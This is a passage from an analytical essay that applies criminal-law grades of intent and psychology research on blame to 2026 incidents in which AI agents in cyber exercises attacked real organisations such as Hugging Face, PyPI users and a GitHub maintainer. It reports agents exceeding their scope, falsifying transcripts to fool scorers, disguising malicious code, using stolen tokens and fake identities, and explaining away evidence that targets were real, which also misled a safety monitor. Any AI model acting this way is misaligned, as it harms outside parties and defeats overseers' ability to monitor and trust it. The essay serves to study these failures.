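OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, which could also explain why an agent would break into a company but balk at sending an email. METR understands that the research model was not "helpful-only", meaning trained without the usual refusals, so it may still have refused other kinds of tasks. This explanation is a guess, and nobody outside OpenAI can test it on the research model while the company withholds access.

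A trained refusal can still be a form of concern, but its practical effect depends on what triggers it. An agent that refuses an act because of its label may still carry out an equally harmful act that has no familiar label.

### Limits on how much the agents cared

An agent that joined the attack can have given only limited weight to Hugging Face's losses. In the invented example from earlier sections, breaking in gains the agent 0.13 and causes the company an expected harm of 6, so an agent that joins must give the company's losses a weight, *w*, below about 0.02.

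Refusing to destroy something can set a lower limit. Suppose that deleting the company's machines would do it harm *D* and bring the agent a gain *g*. Deletion is then worth *g* − *wD* to the agent, which spares the machines if this is zero or less, so:

*w* ≥ *g* ÷ *D*

If deletion offers a gain, sparing the machines shows some concern. If deletion offers no gain, a completely indifferent agent would spare them too. If deletion would end useful access, *g* is negative, and even a slightly malicious agent would spare them. The table uses a *D* of 100.

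| What the agent does | Effect on the agent of doing the harmful act | What follows about *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the attack | Gains 0.13 | Below about 0.02 |
| Stays out of the attack | Would have gained 0.13 | At least about 0.02 |
| Spares machines that were in its way | Would have gained 0.05 | At least 0.0005 |
| Spares machines that made no difference to it | None | At least 0 |
| Spares machines it was using | Would have lost 0.10 | At least −0.001 |

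Nothing published suggests that deleting Hugging Face's machines would have helped any agent, so the last two rows probably describe the real case best. If so, the agents' restraint doesn't show that they gave any weight to the company's interests.

Some agents were willing to try destruction when it did offer a gain. Several volunteered to crash the programs they had been told to attack, hoping that easier versions would replace them. But those programs were part of the exercise, so this doesn't show that the agents would have treated an outsider's machines the same way.

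The agents that stayed out of the hacking are better evidence of concern. If they expected the same gain and the same harm as the agents that joined, their refusal implies that they gave the company a weight of at least 0.02. Destructive action to protect private data would be even stronger evidence, because it takes effort and brings the agent nothing. These lower limits hold only if the agent acted to prevent harm, since an agent following a rule against hacking would stay out whatever weight it gave the company.

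The upper limit also has a weakness, because it depends on what the agent expected. The figure of 6 assumes a 60 per cent chance of a repair bill that harms the company by 10. An agent that put the chance at 1 per cent would expect a harm of only 0.1, which is less than 0.13, so it would join the attack even if it cared about the company's losses as much as its own. Joining without having thought about the damage is therefore better evidence of inattention than of indifference. The upper limit is most reliable for agents that had recognised the harm, such as the one that wrote about "real infrastructure harm" and went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

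The same arithmetic makes the email veto look even less like a weighing of harms. If 38148C gave everyone outside the exercise a weight below 0.02, and the email would have harmed its recipient by 0.01, that harm would have counted for less than 0.0002 in its decision. Raising the chance of a pass by even one in a thousand, for itself or for another agent it wanted to help, would have been worth more than five times as much. The email might have worked, since agents that requested access to private datasets on 10 July sometimes got it. It seems more likely that 38148C recognised the email as social engineering and rejected it than that it cared much more about a researcher's inbox than about a company's servers, or feared exposure and didn't write that down.

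### Less malice, more knowledge

Restraint is evidence against a wish to harm. An agent with a weight of −0.01 would have valued deleting the machines at 1, as much as a pass, and losing access worth 0.10 would not have deterred it. So the agent that had the key and didn't use it had no strong wish to damage Hugging Face.

The evidence is weaker for agents that may never have been able to do damage. OpenAI describes the administrator-level access that agents gained to one group of machines as read-only, although they could create new programs in two other groups. A hostile agent might also have postponed any destruction until it had finished searching, and many agents never reached that point. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Still, no agent expresses a wish to hurt the company in the published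 passages of reasoning.

The same restraint makes it harder to argue that an agent didn't know what it was doing. The agent with the key held back because the machines were running, belonged to Hugging Face and weren't part of its task. An agent that thought they were just part of the exercise would have had little reason to hesitate.

One agent's refusal can also alert others to a problem. In the message that OpenAI quotes, the agent called running commands on Hugging Face's servers off-task and questioned whether it was ethical. Any agent that read the message and carried on had notice of the objection, though OpenAI does not report how many did so. The refusals are also relevant to negligence, because they show that some agents recognised the problem. The other agents ran on similar or identical models and read the same board, so they could probably have recognised it too.

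### Hiding things from a scorer

When someone hides what he has done, by lying, destroying records or running away, courts often let a jury treat this as evidence that he knew it was wrong, which lawyers call consciousness of guilt. Concealment is usually only supporting evidence, because innocent people also hide things out of fear or embarrassment. It supports that inference only if the person meant to hide the act, did so because he knew it was wrong, and had in mind the wrong he is accused of. For example, a man who lies to the police about where he spent the night may be hiding an affair rather than a burglary.

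Agents tried to hide things. METR found falsified records of an agent's actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around half. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but warns that it might have missed more skilful tampering.

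OpenAI's technical report says that no observed attempt affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, because the false results were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The reports could both be right if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. It matters for judging OpenAI's safeguards, but much less for judging intent, because an agent can try to hide something and fail.

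In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim in tampering was always to fool the scorer, never a person. The timing supports this. At least 30 transcripts contained falsified records by the end of 9 July, and agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials until the next morning, so those records could not have been falsified to cover up the break-in. METR also searched for attempts to falsify the written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although anyone reading that reasoning would have seen the plans to cheat.

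The tampering therefore shows that agents knew they were breaking the rules of the exercise, but it is little evidence of whether they knew they were wronging Hugging Face. Similarly, a student who hides his notes from exam-marking software knows that notes are banned, but he may not know that the friend who gave them to him stole them.

Concealment is also weaker evidence of guilt when the target is a program. Someone who hides something from a colleague usually expects disapproval. A program only returns a pass or a fail, so an agent may treat it as an obstacle, much as a job applicant fills a CV with keywords to get past an automated filter. The concealment is still some evidence, because people write the scorer's rules, and an agent that understood this knew it was deceiving them too. One agent considered removing an earlier sight of the flag from its transcript and asked itself whether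 this was ethical, which would be an odd question if it saw the scorer only as an obstacle.

### Hiding things from people

The misleading labels are better evidence of guilty knowledge, because they concerned the intrusion itself and Hugging Face's staff might have read them. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private code repository and labeled it temporary network diagnostics, not to be merged. Another labeled a malicious file a formatting test. METR thinks the agents chose this wording to look innocuous.

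The first label was half true. The change was meant to make Hugging Face's systems send out a signal, which is a kind of network test, and the request not to merge it would have helped keep it out of the company's products. But the agent didn't disclose in the label that an intruder had written the change. It most likely described the change this way because it knew the company would not have agreed to it, which is evidence that the agent knew it lacked permission.

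Another agent was choosing which stolen token to use to request access to a dataset. It picked the one whose account looked most established, because the dataset's owner seemed more likely to approve a request from that account. The agent must have known that access needed approval, and it was trying to get that approval under somebody else's name.

There are only a few cases like these. METR found that agents rarely reasoned about evading people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. This is good evidence that they meant to get past the check, but weaker evidence of guilt than an attempt to hide what they had done.

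noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a post on a company blog, labels the attack's last day "exfiltration, persistence and cleanup". Cleanup could mean destroying evidence, but it could also mean removing files that the agents no longer needed.

### Why no agent raised the alarm

The three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did, were fewer than one in 200.

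The agents gave various reasons for not reporting problems. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another was confident that agents were using a third party's data without permission and considered reporting it, but decided that it had no way to report it externally. METR points out that such agents did not look for a way. By then, agents had reached the open internet and some had email credentials, and Hugging Face accepts reports of security concerns by email. However, the same qualms that stopped the email to the dataset's owner might also have stopped a warning sent from the same hijacked account.

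Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. One saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment. It had recognised the danger but reported it only to other agents.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *how on earth did openai train a model that is more loyal* concludes that most of the agents "explicitly chose loyalty to other AI agents over humans", which is a stronger claim than METR's evidence supports. Agents did go out of their way to help one another, but for nearly all of them, silence is evidence that they never thought of telling a human, and an agent that never considered this did not choose between humans and other agents.

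Silence is also weak evidence of concealment, because people who witness a crime usually have no legal duty to report it. It is better evidence of how much an agent cared about Hugging Face. An agent that had already refused to join the attack had little to lose by warning the company. If any of these agents considered warning it and decided not to, they cared less about the company than their refusal suggests.

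## Agents that believed their targets were simulated

OpenAI's agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their exercise. In other incidents in 2026, agents attacked real organisations while writing that their surroundings were simulated or that the target was part of the exercise. If they believed this, they made a mistake of fact. A person who makes such a mistake may lack the knowledge or purpose that an offence requires.

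After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

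### What the Claude models saw and did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of the fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for most of a long run without success, then looked for anything else the company owned and found a real company with almost the same name. It described the real company's site as real and its 433 accounts as belonging to real users, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and apparently deleted one account. The model attacked the same company in three other runs. According to Anthropic, it eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

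Claude Mythos 5 read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and wait for the company to install it. When it encountered PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", and concluded that it was in a simulation after all. Its reasons were that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct, and that it did not recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates, though those authorities were genuine.

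Mythos 5 then needed an email address to open a PyPI account. The email providers it tried required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. The model believed the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

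The third model, an internal research model, lost its target because the machine was configured to shut down after 24 hours. While searching for the machine, it reached the internet and tested whether the internet was real. After deliberating for about 50,000 tokens, it decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It mistook some neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, broke into one and installed a remote-control script. When it later noticed a real company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

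Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real system and continued, while Mythos 5 suspected its target was real but persuaded itself otherwise. The research model investigated, reached the wrong answer, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

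In July Anthropic also said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and it mainly blamed the test set-up. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

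The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from stopping. The model then broke into an outsider's machine that it thought was part of the exercise.

### Mythos 5 in the UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in its own evaluations that July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's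 43 runs.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* notes that the prompt specified which networks were in and out of scope, but neither explained how agents could use the public internet nor forbade social engineering.

In the most serious run, which lasted over 30 hours, Mythos 5 could not find a way into its simulated target. It concluded that the target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a repository there without properly establishing that it was connected to the exercise. The model submitted malicious code to the repository, which a real developer maintained, then used fake identities to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model edited its earlier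 activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to insert the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

In several runs, a faulty prompt forbade the intended way in, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. Mythos 5 had such a prompt in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum. These are not the ten runs that involved unsanctioned actions on the internet. AISI says that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, but its summary does not include a number for these. An impossible task cannot explain the overstepping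 in those runs, although a very difficult one might.

### Honest mistakes, unreasonable mistakes and wilful blindness

Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who sincerely believes they have permission does not knowingly act without it, even if the belief is unreasonable, but they may still be reckless or negligent.

Wilful blindness covers people who avoid finding out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The *Model Penal Code*'s rule about high probability does not require deliberate steps, but it makes an exception for someone who actually believes that the fact is not true.

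Suppose the courier's employer has told him that the houses on today's round are a film set. He makes an honest and reasonable mistake when he cuts through the first garden. If he then passes a family eating breakfast, sees no cameras, and still assumes they are actors, his mistake is no longer reasonable. If he strongly suspects that they live there and puts on headphones to avoid hearing them object, he is wilfully blind.

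The incidents fit these categories roughly as follows:

| Agent | What it apparently got wrong | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | Whether the internet was real | Honest mistake that became less reasonable |
| Opus 4.7 | Whether the real company had agreed to take part | Unreasonable mistake |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Whether the outsider's machine was part of the exercise | Unreasonable mistake |
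| Mythos 5, PyPI | Whether the internet was real | Recklessness at first, then an unreasonable mistake |
| Mythos 5, UK test | Whether the people it targeted were real | Unreasonable mistake at best |

The research model has the best excuse. Anthropic had misinformed it, and Anthropic's staff also mistakenly thought the internet was closed. The model tested whether it was in a simulation, and some of the results suggested that it was. Its mistake became harder to defend as it went from studying the internet to attacking machines it found there.

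Opus 4.7 needs a different excuse, because it correctly believed that the company was real. Its mistake was to think it had permission. When Anthropic later interrupted the record and asked the model whether it was authorised, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had none. The mistake is a poor excuse, because one obvious question was enough to correct it and Opus 4.7 never asked itself that question. The early version of Opus 4.6 never questioned its authority either, but it repeatedly tried to give up, which makes it seem less determined to cause trouble.

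Mythos 5's conduct on PyPI comes closest to wilful blindness but doesn't quite fit the legal category. The model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, but it didn't deliberately avoid the answer either. It kept encountering evidence and explaining it away. When Anthropic interrupted the record shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged in up to about 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. If those answers reflect what it would have recognised at the time, it was reckless when it chose the plan. The figure had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. If the model had sincerely convinced itself by then, the Code's exception would rule out a finding of knowledge.

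In the UK test, Mythos 5 didn't even have the excuse of false information about the internet. It was in a simulated network, but AISI had given it access to the real internet, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that the institute told the model otherwise. The edited history doesn't show whether the model thought the maintainer was real, because an agent that thought he was a character in the exercise would still need to fool him to win.

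### How far evidence should move a belief

An agent whose developer has told it that nothing is real should not abandon that belief at the first odd detail, because test designers build realistic details in. But the details should add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that its target is real, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each sign of reality, such as a genuine certificate, is twice as likely if the target is real as if it is simulated. By Bayes' rule, each sign doubles the odds, so after *n* signs:

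odds that the target is real = 2ⁿ ÷ 99

After two signs the chance is about 4 per cent, after seven 56 per cent and after ten 91 per cent, assuming the signs are independent. But a designer who copied one website convincingly probably copied others just as well, so later signs should count for less.

Signs of a simulation halve the odds in the same way, so a biased reading of the evidence can greatly change the estimate. When Anthropic showed the research model's observations one by one to a separate instance of the same model, that instance classified 66 per cent as pointing to the real internet. During the run, the model had classified only 31 per cent as signs of reality and 38 per cent as signs of a simulation. Given twenty observations of equal strength, the separate instance would count about 13 for reality and, if the rest all favour a simulation, 7 against. The net six doublings would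 give a 39 per cent chance that the internet is real. The model in the run would count about 6 for and 8 against, which would give a 0.25 per cent chance.

An agent can be correct that its target is probably simulated and still be reckless to attack it. In the invented example from earlier sections, a break-in gains the agent 0.13 and causes an expected harm of 6 if the company is real. An agent that cared as much about the company's losses as about its own would go ahead only if the chance that the company was real was below 0.13 ÷ 6, or about 2 per cent. With the figures above, two signs that the company is real are enough to push the chance past that limit.

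In a real exchange, Anthropic interrupted the record of a Mythos 5 run at the point where the model had noticed signs of the real internet, and asked for the probability that its target was real. The model answered 5 per cent. Anthropic gave it no new evidence, but asked why it was proceeding in that case. The model then called its figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. With the invented stakes, a change of that size would be roughly enough to decide whether the model had to stop or could continue.

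### Sincere, habitual or convenient?

That revision looks convenient, and other results from Anthropic's September assessment support that reading. Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems, but seldom did so during the PyPI run. When separate instances of the model saw each output from the run in isolation, they judged 79 per cent to be likely products of real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

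When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers, up from 13 per cent. When it admitted this and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

Anthropic still found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Its tools for reading the model's internal activity detected signs of doubt at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce made-up explanations, however, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. When researchers edited the record to make the target look more real, Mythos 5 expressed more doubt but mostly continued, and only an unambiguous statement stopped it.

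Habit may explain some of this. Models train mostly in simulations, so guessing "simulation" when in doubt has usually been correct. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, then did it because "it's a sandbox anyway". Anthropic found such reasoning in about 0.025 per cent of the model's training episodes, and it became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. Habit also doesn't explain why the model would be more candid in private.

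On the most plausible reading of the PyPI run, the agent's belief that its target was simulated was convenient but may have been sincere. Drivers can similarly talk themselves into believing that a parking space is legal and then be surprised by the ticket. A sincere belief of this kind may rule out knowledge, but it is a weak excuse in both cases because wanting to continue helped to produce it.

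Some attacks are harder to attribute to a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the UK evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. One possible defence is that the question may prompt a judgement that the model would not have made by itself, as happened with the web agents in *SEAM*. Even then, the model was negligent or reckless about the people it targeted, and this was hardly an honest mistake, because it could give the answer as soon as anyone asked.

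### Models that suspect a test everywhere

Suspicion of being tested is now common among the most capable models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* noted in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be even more aware of tests than Anthropic's leading public model. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96 per cent of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

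That suspicion was correct, but it was different from the belief in the PyPI run. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct has a reason to behave well, whereas a model in an open hacking exercise knows it is in a test and mistakenly thinks that everyone it meets is part of it. The 96 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would excuse an attack in this way, but it does make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Newer models overstepped much less than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI re-created the incidents. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test.

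If a model almost always suspects that it is in a test, its suspicion is also weak evidence of one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model voices suspicion in 96 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real tasks. Its suspicion then multiplies the odds of a test by only 0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2. But suspicion does depend partly on how realistic the setting is. In November 2025 AISI reported that a more realistic simulation of a coding agent's workplace substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test.

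An agent's claim that its target is simulated can also mislead software meant to catch dangerous behaviour. When one of Anthropic's monitors had access to Mythos 5's reasoning in the PyPI run, it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the references to a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

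Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. This is sensible for developers, whatever one thinks about blame, because a model that attacks whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that its target is simulated could hit a real target in up to one in twenty attacks, even if its estimates are accurate.

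## How observers judge intent in harmful side effects

Readers of an agent's transcript, or of a news story about the agent, have to infer what it wanted and knew. They rely on the same habits they use to judge people, including calling a side effect intentional partly because it is bad.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this with 78 people in a Manhattan park (*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, 2003). Each read one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other.

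Of those who read the harm story, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the help story, 77 per cent said that he had not helped it intentionally and 23 per cent said that he had. Knobe states the 23 per cent figure in a later reply to critics. The published statistics fit two groups of 39 people, with 32 readers of the harm story and 9 readers of the help story answering "intentionally".

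In both stories, the chairman foresees the effect and doesn't care about it. Knobe found a similar difference among 42 people who read about a lieutenant interested only in capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally, but only 30 per cent said he had intentionally moved them out when the order had that effect. A review, *The Knobe Effect*, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

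Hugging Face's repair costs were also a side effect, so a reader who calls them intentional may mainly be reacting to how bad they were. The July agents had a better excuse than the chairman in one respect, because the vice-president had warned him about the harm, while nothing published shows that most of the agents thought about repairs.

### Why the answers differ

Knobe argues that moral judgment affects people's willingness to call something intentional. In his two experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harm stories and 1.4 for praise in the help stories, on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional. This correlation fits his explanation but doesn't prove that the blame came first.

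Another explanation is that people notice when someone breaks a norm. Most people think a company should avoid harming the environment, so a chairman who goes ahead anyway reveals something about his priorities. A chairman who happens to help the environment while making money reveals very little. If this is right, people's answers are partly a sensible inference about the chairman's attitudes. Similarly, when an AI agent ignores a limit, this is evidence that it gave the limit little weight, not that it wanted the harm.

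A third group of researchers think people call the harm intentional because the question gives them no other way to express blame. People may worry that saying the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally would seem to excuse him. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood tested this by offering participants a statement that the chairman didn't act intentionally, but did act knowingly and deserved blame. Participants tended to agree with it, which suggested that they hadn't really thought the harm was intentional.

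Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler argue in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled* that participants may have agreed that the chairman acted intentionally only because they wanted to blame him. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed the chairman. About 52 per cent ranked first the statement that he had acted intentionally and was to blame, and 21 per cent preferred the one that blamed him without calling the harm intentional. The sample was small and came from advertisements for a free personality test, but a second study with 250 people had similar results. Most people who say the chairman acted intentionally probably do mean it.

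Observers could still be wrong about intent. Knobe says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. The word "intentionally" is difficult for investigators because it seems to mix what someone was trying to do with how badly they behaved.

### Guilty states of mind in machines

People also attribute guilty states of mind to machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people became seriously ill in the versions with a dry season, but the fertiliser harmed nobody in those with heavy rain.

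Participants attributed similar levels of knowledge to the human, the company and the robot. When they could choose more cautious wording, such as "had information" or "knew" in quotation marks, they did not prefer it for the robot, so they didn't seem to be speaking metaphorically. However, the story told them what Jarvis knew, and accepting that is much easier than inferring knowledge from millions of words of reasoning. Stuart and Kneer also suspect that people mistakenly go from treating a robot as goal-directed to crediting it with a mind.

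Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. They also seemed to think it knew less, though the evidence for this was weaker. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when real harm occurs, people want to find a human to hold responsible.

A robot's appearance may also affect how people judge its intent. *You Did That on Purpose!* (2024) reports the Knobe effect for a human and for an android, which closely resembles a person, but not for a less human-like robot. An agent's appearance doesn't show what it was trying to do, so this is another reason to be cautious about such judgments.

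Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story much closer to the July intrusion. A user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. In another experiment, where the user ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. Participants still blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. When an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack banks, they gave the human 94, compared with 74 for the AI when the roles were reversed.

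Participants in these experiments blamed the AI's developer as well as the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the developer as at least as much a cause of the losses as the AI. Their ratings of the AI barely changed, while their ratings of the user fell. But participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one without blaming another less.

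Jurors often have to divide fault into shares. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 mock jurors to do this for accidental harms, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked for new shares. Three participants had each given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company that deployed the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI in the same case, but they reassigned the AI's share differently:

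| Participant | Victim | Deploying company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, and the second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or user took on some of the AI's share. The figure is 27 per cent if proportional increases don't count.

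In the July intrusion, OpenAI was both the deploying company and the user. If jurors assigned less fault to OpenAI, they would probably assign more to Hugging Face for the weaknesses in its systems, or to the people who had left their credentials exposed. Describing the agents as the culprits could therefore hurt the victims.

It is less clear that people blame machines because they believe machines have minds, as *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) proposed. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and thinking that everyday AI systems can plan or feel. But they defined fault as carelessness, and people can call a machine careless without thinking it knew anything.

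### Confusing knowledge with recklessness

Even when the actor is human, people have trouble telling the *Model Penal Code*'s grades apart. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) gave 201 people short stories in which a man called John causes harm, for example by leaving planks on a bike trail. Participants read the definitions of the grades and chose the one they thought matched John's state of mind.

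Investigators might hope to correct individual mistakes by having three people label each case and taking the majority answer. If each reader is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

| John's actual state of mind | One reader is right | At least two of three are right |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 88% |
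| Knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| Recklessness | 40% | 35% |
| Negligence | 48% | 47% |
| Blameless | 88% | 96% |

The first column of percentages comes from the experiment. Participants did better in every category than the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so they understood something about each one. Taking a majority vote improves accuracy only when each reader is right more than half the time, so a majority would identify recklessness even less often than a single reader.

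The stories also made the task fairly easy, because they described John's state of mind in phrases like "practically certain" or "aware there is a substantial risk". Nine criminal law professors sorted 84 per cent of them correctly. An agent's transcript is rarely so explicit, and untrained readers would probably do worse at judging one.

Reading the definitions did not lead people to punish knowing harm more than reckless harm either. In later work, Ginther, Shen and colleagues found that people consider recklessness enough for punishment where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge. A reader who thinks an agent deserves punishment may therefore have little reason to consider whether it acted knowingly or recklessly.

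These experiments concerned results, but Shen and colleagues think it is much simpler to judge whether someone knew about a circumstance. A finding that an agent knew it lacked permission is therefore probably more reliable than a finding that it knew Hugging Face would have to rebuild its machines.

### "Rogue" agents that did as they were told

News coverage of the intrusion gave two apparently opposite accounts of what the agents had done. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* notes that headlines had called the agent "rogue", a word that suggests rebellion or malice. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word, saying that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Kervin (2026) went further on 3 August in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, saying of the models that "nobody told them not to".

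Scientific American also used the word "rogue" for the UK tests that month, in the headline *AI agents went rogue again*. The article quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objects to the word. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thinks talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible.

Both descriptions can be true of the same agent, because the July agents pursued the goal OpenAI had given them in a way OpenAI had ruled out. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" in this limited sense. He told Scientific American that the models had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, without necessarily having malicious goals of their own.

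Each description is false if it is taken to mean more than this. The agents did not do exactly what they were told, because OpenAI had told them to use only the specified flaw, although METR reported that instruction only after Kervin's article appeared. Nothing in the agents' published reasoning supports calling them "rogue" if the word means that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

A reader who sees only the headline may guess the missing facts wrongly. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, average blame for the user was 87 when the user had ordered the hacking and 50 when the user had asked only for money. Someone who takes "did exactly what it was told" to mean that OpenAI ordered the break-in could therefore blame the company for something it didn't do and overlook its failures of containment and monitoring.

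### Labelling a transcript

People who label transcripts can avoid some of these problems by replacing the question of whether an agent acted "intentionally" with three others: was entering the servers a step in its plan, did it realise that the owner had not agreed, and what damage did it expect? Readers can make at least some of these distinctions. Stuart and Kneer's participants generally agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution when the story said so, but not that he wanted it.

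Each answer needs its own grade, because a single label for the whole transcript would hide the differences between the answers. For example, the agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" would get a grade of "purpose" for the entry, probably "knowledge" for the lack of permission, and no grade for the damage, because its reasoning on that point is too vague.

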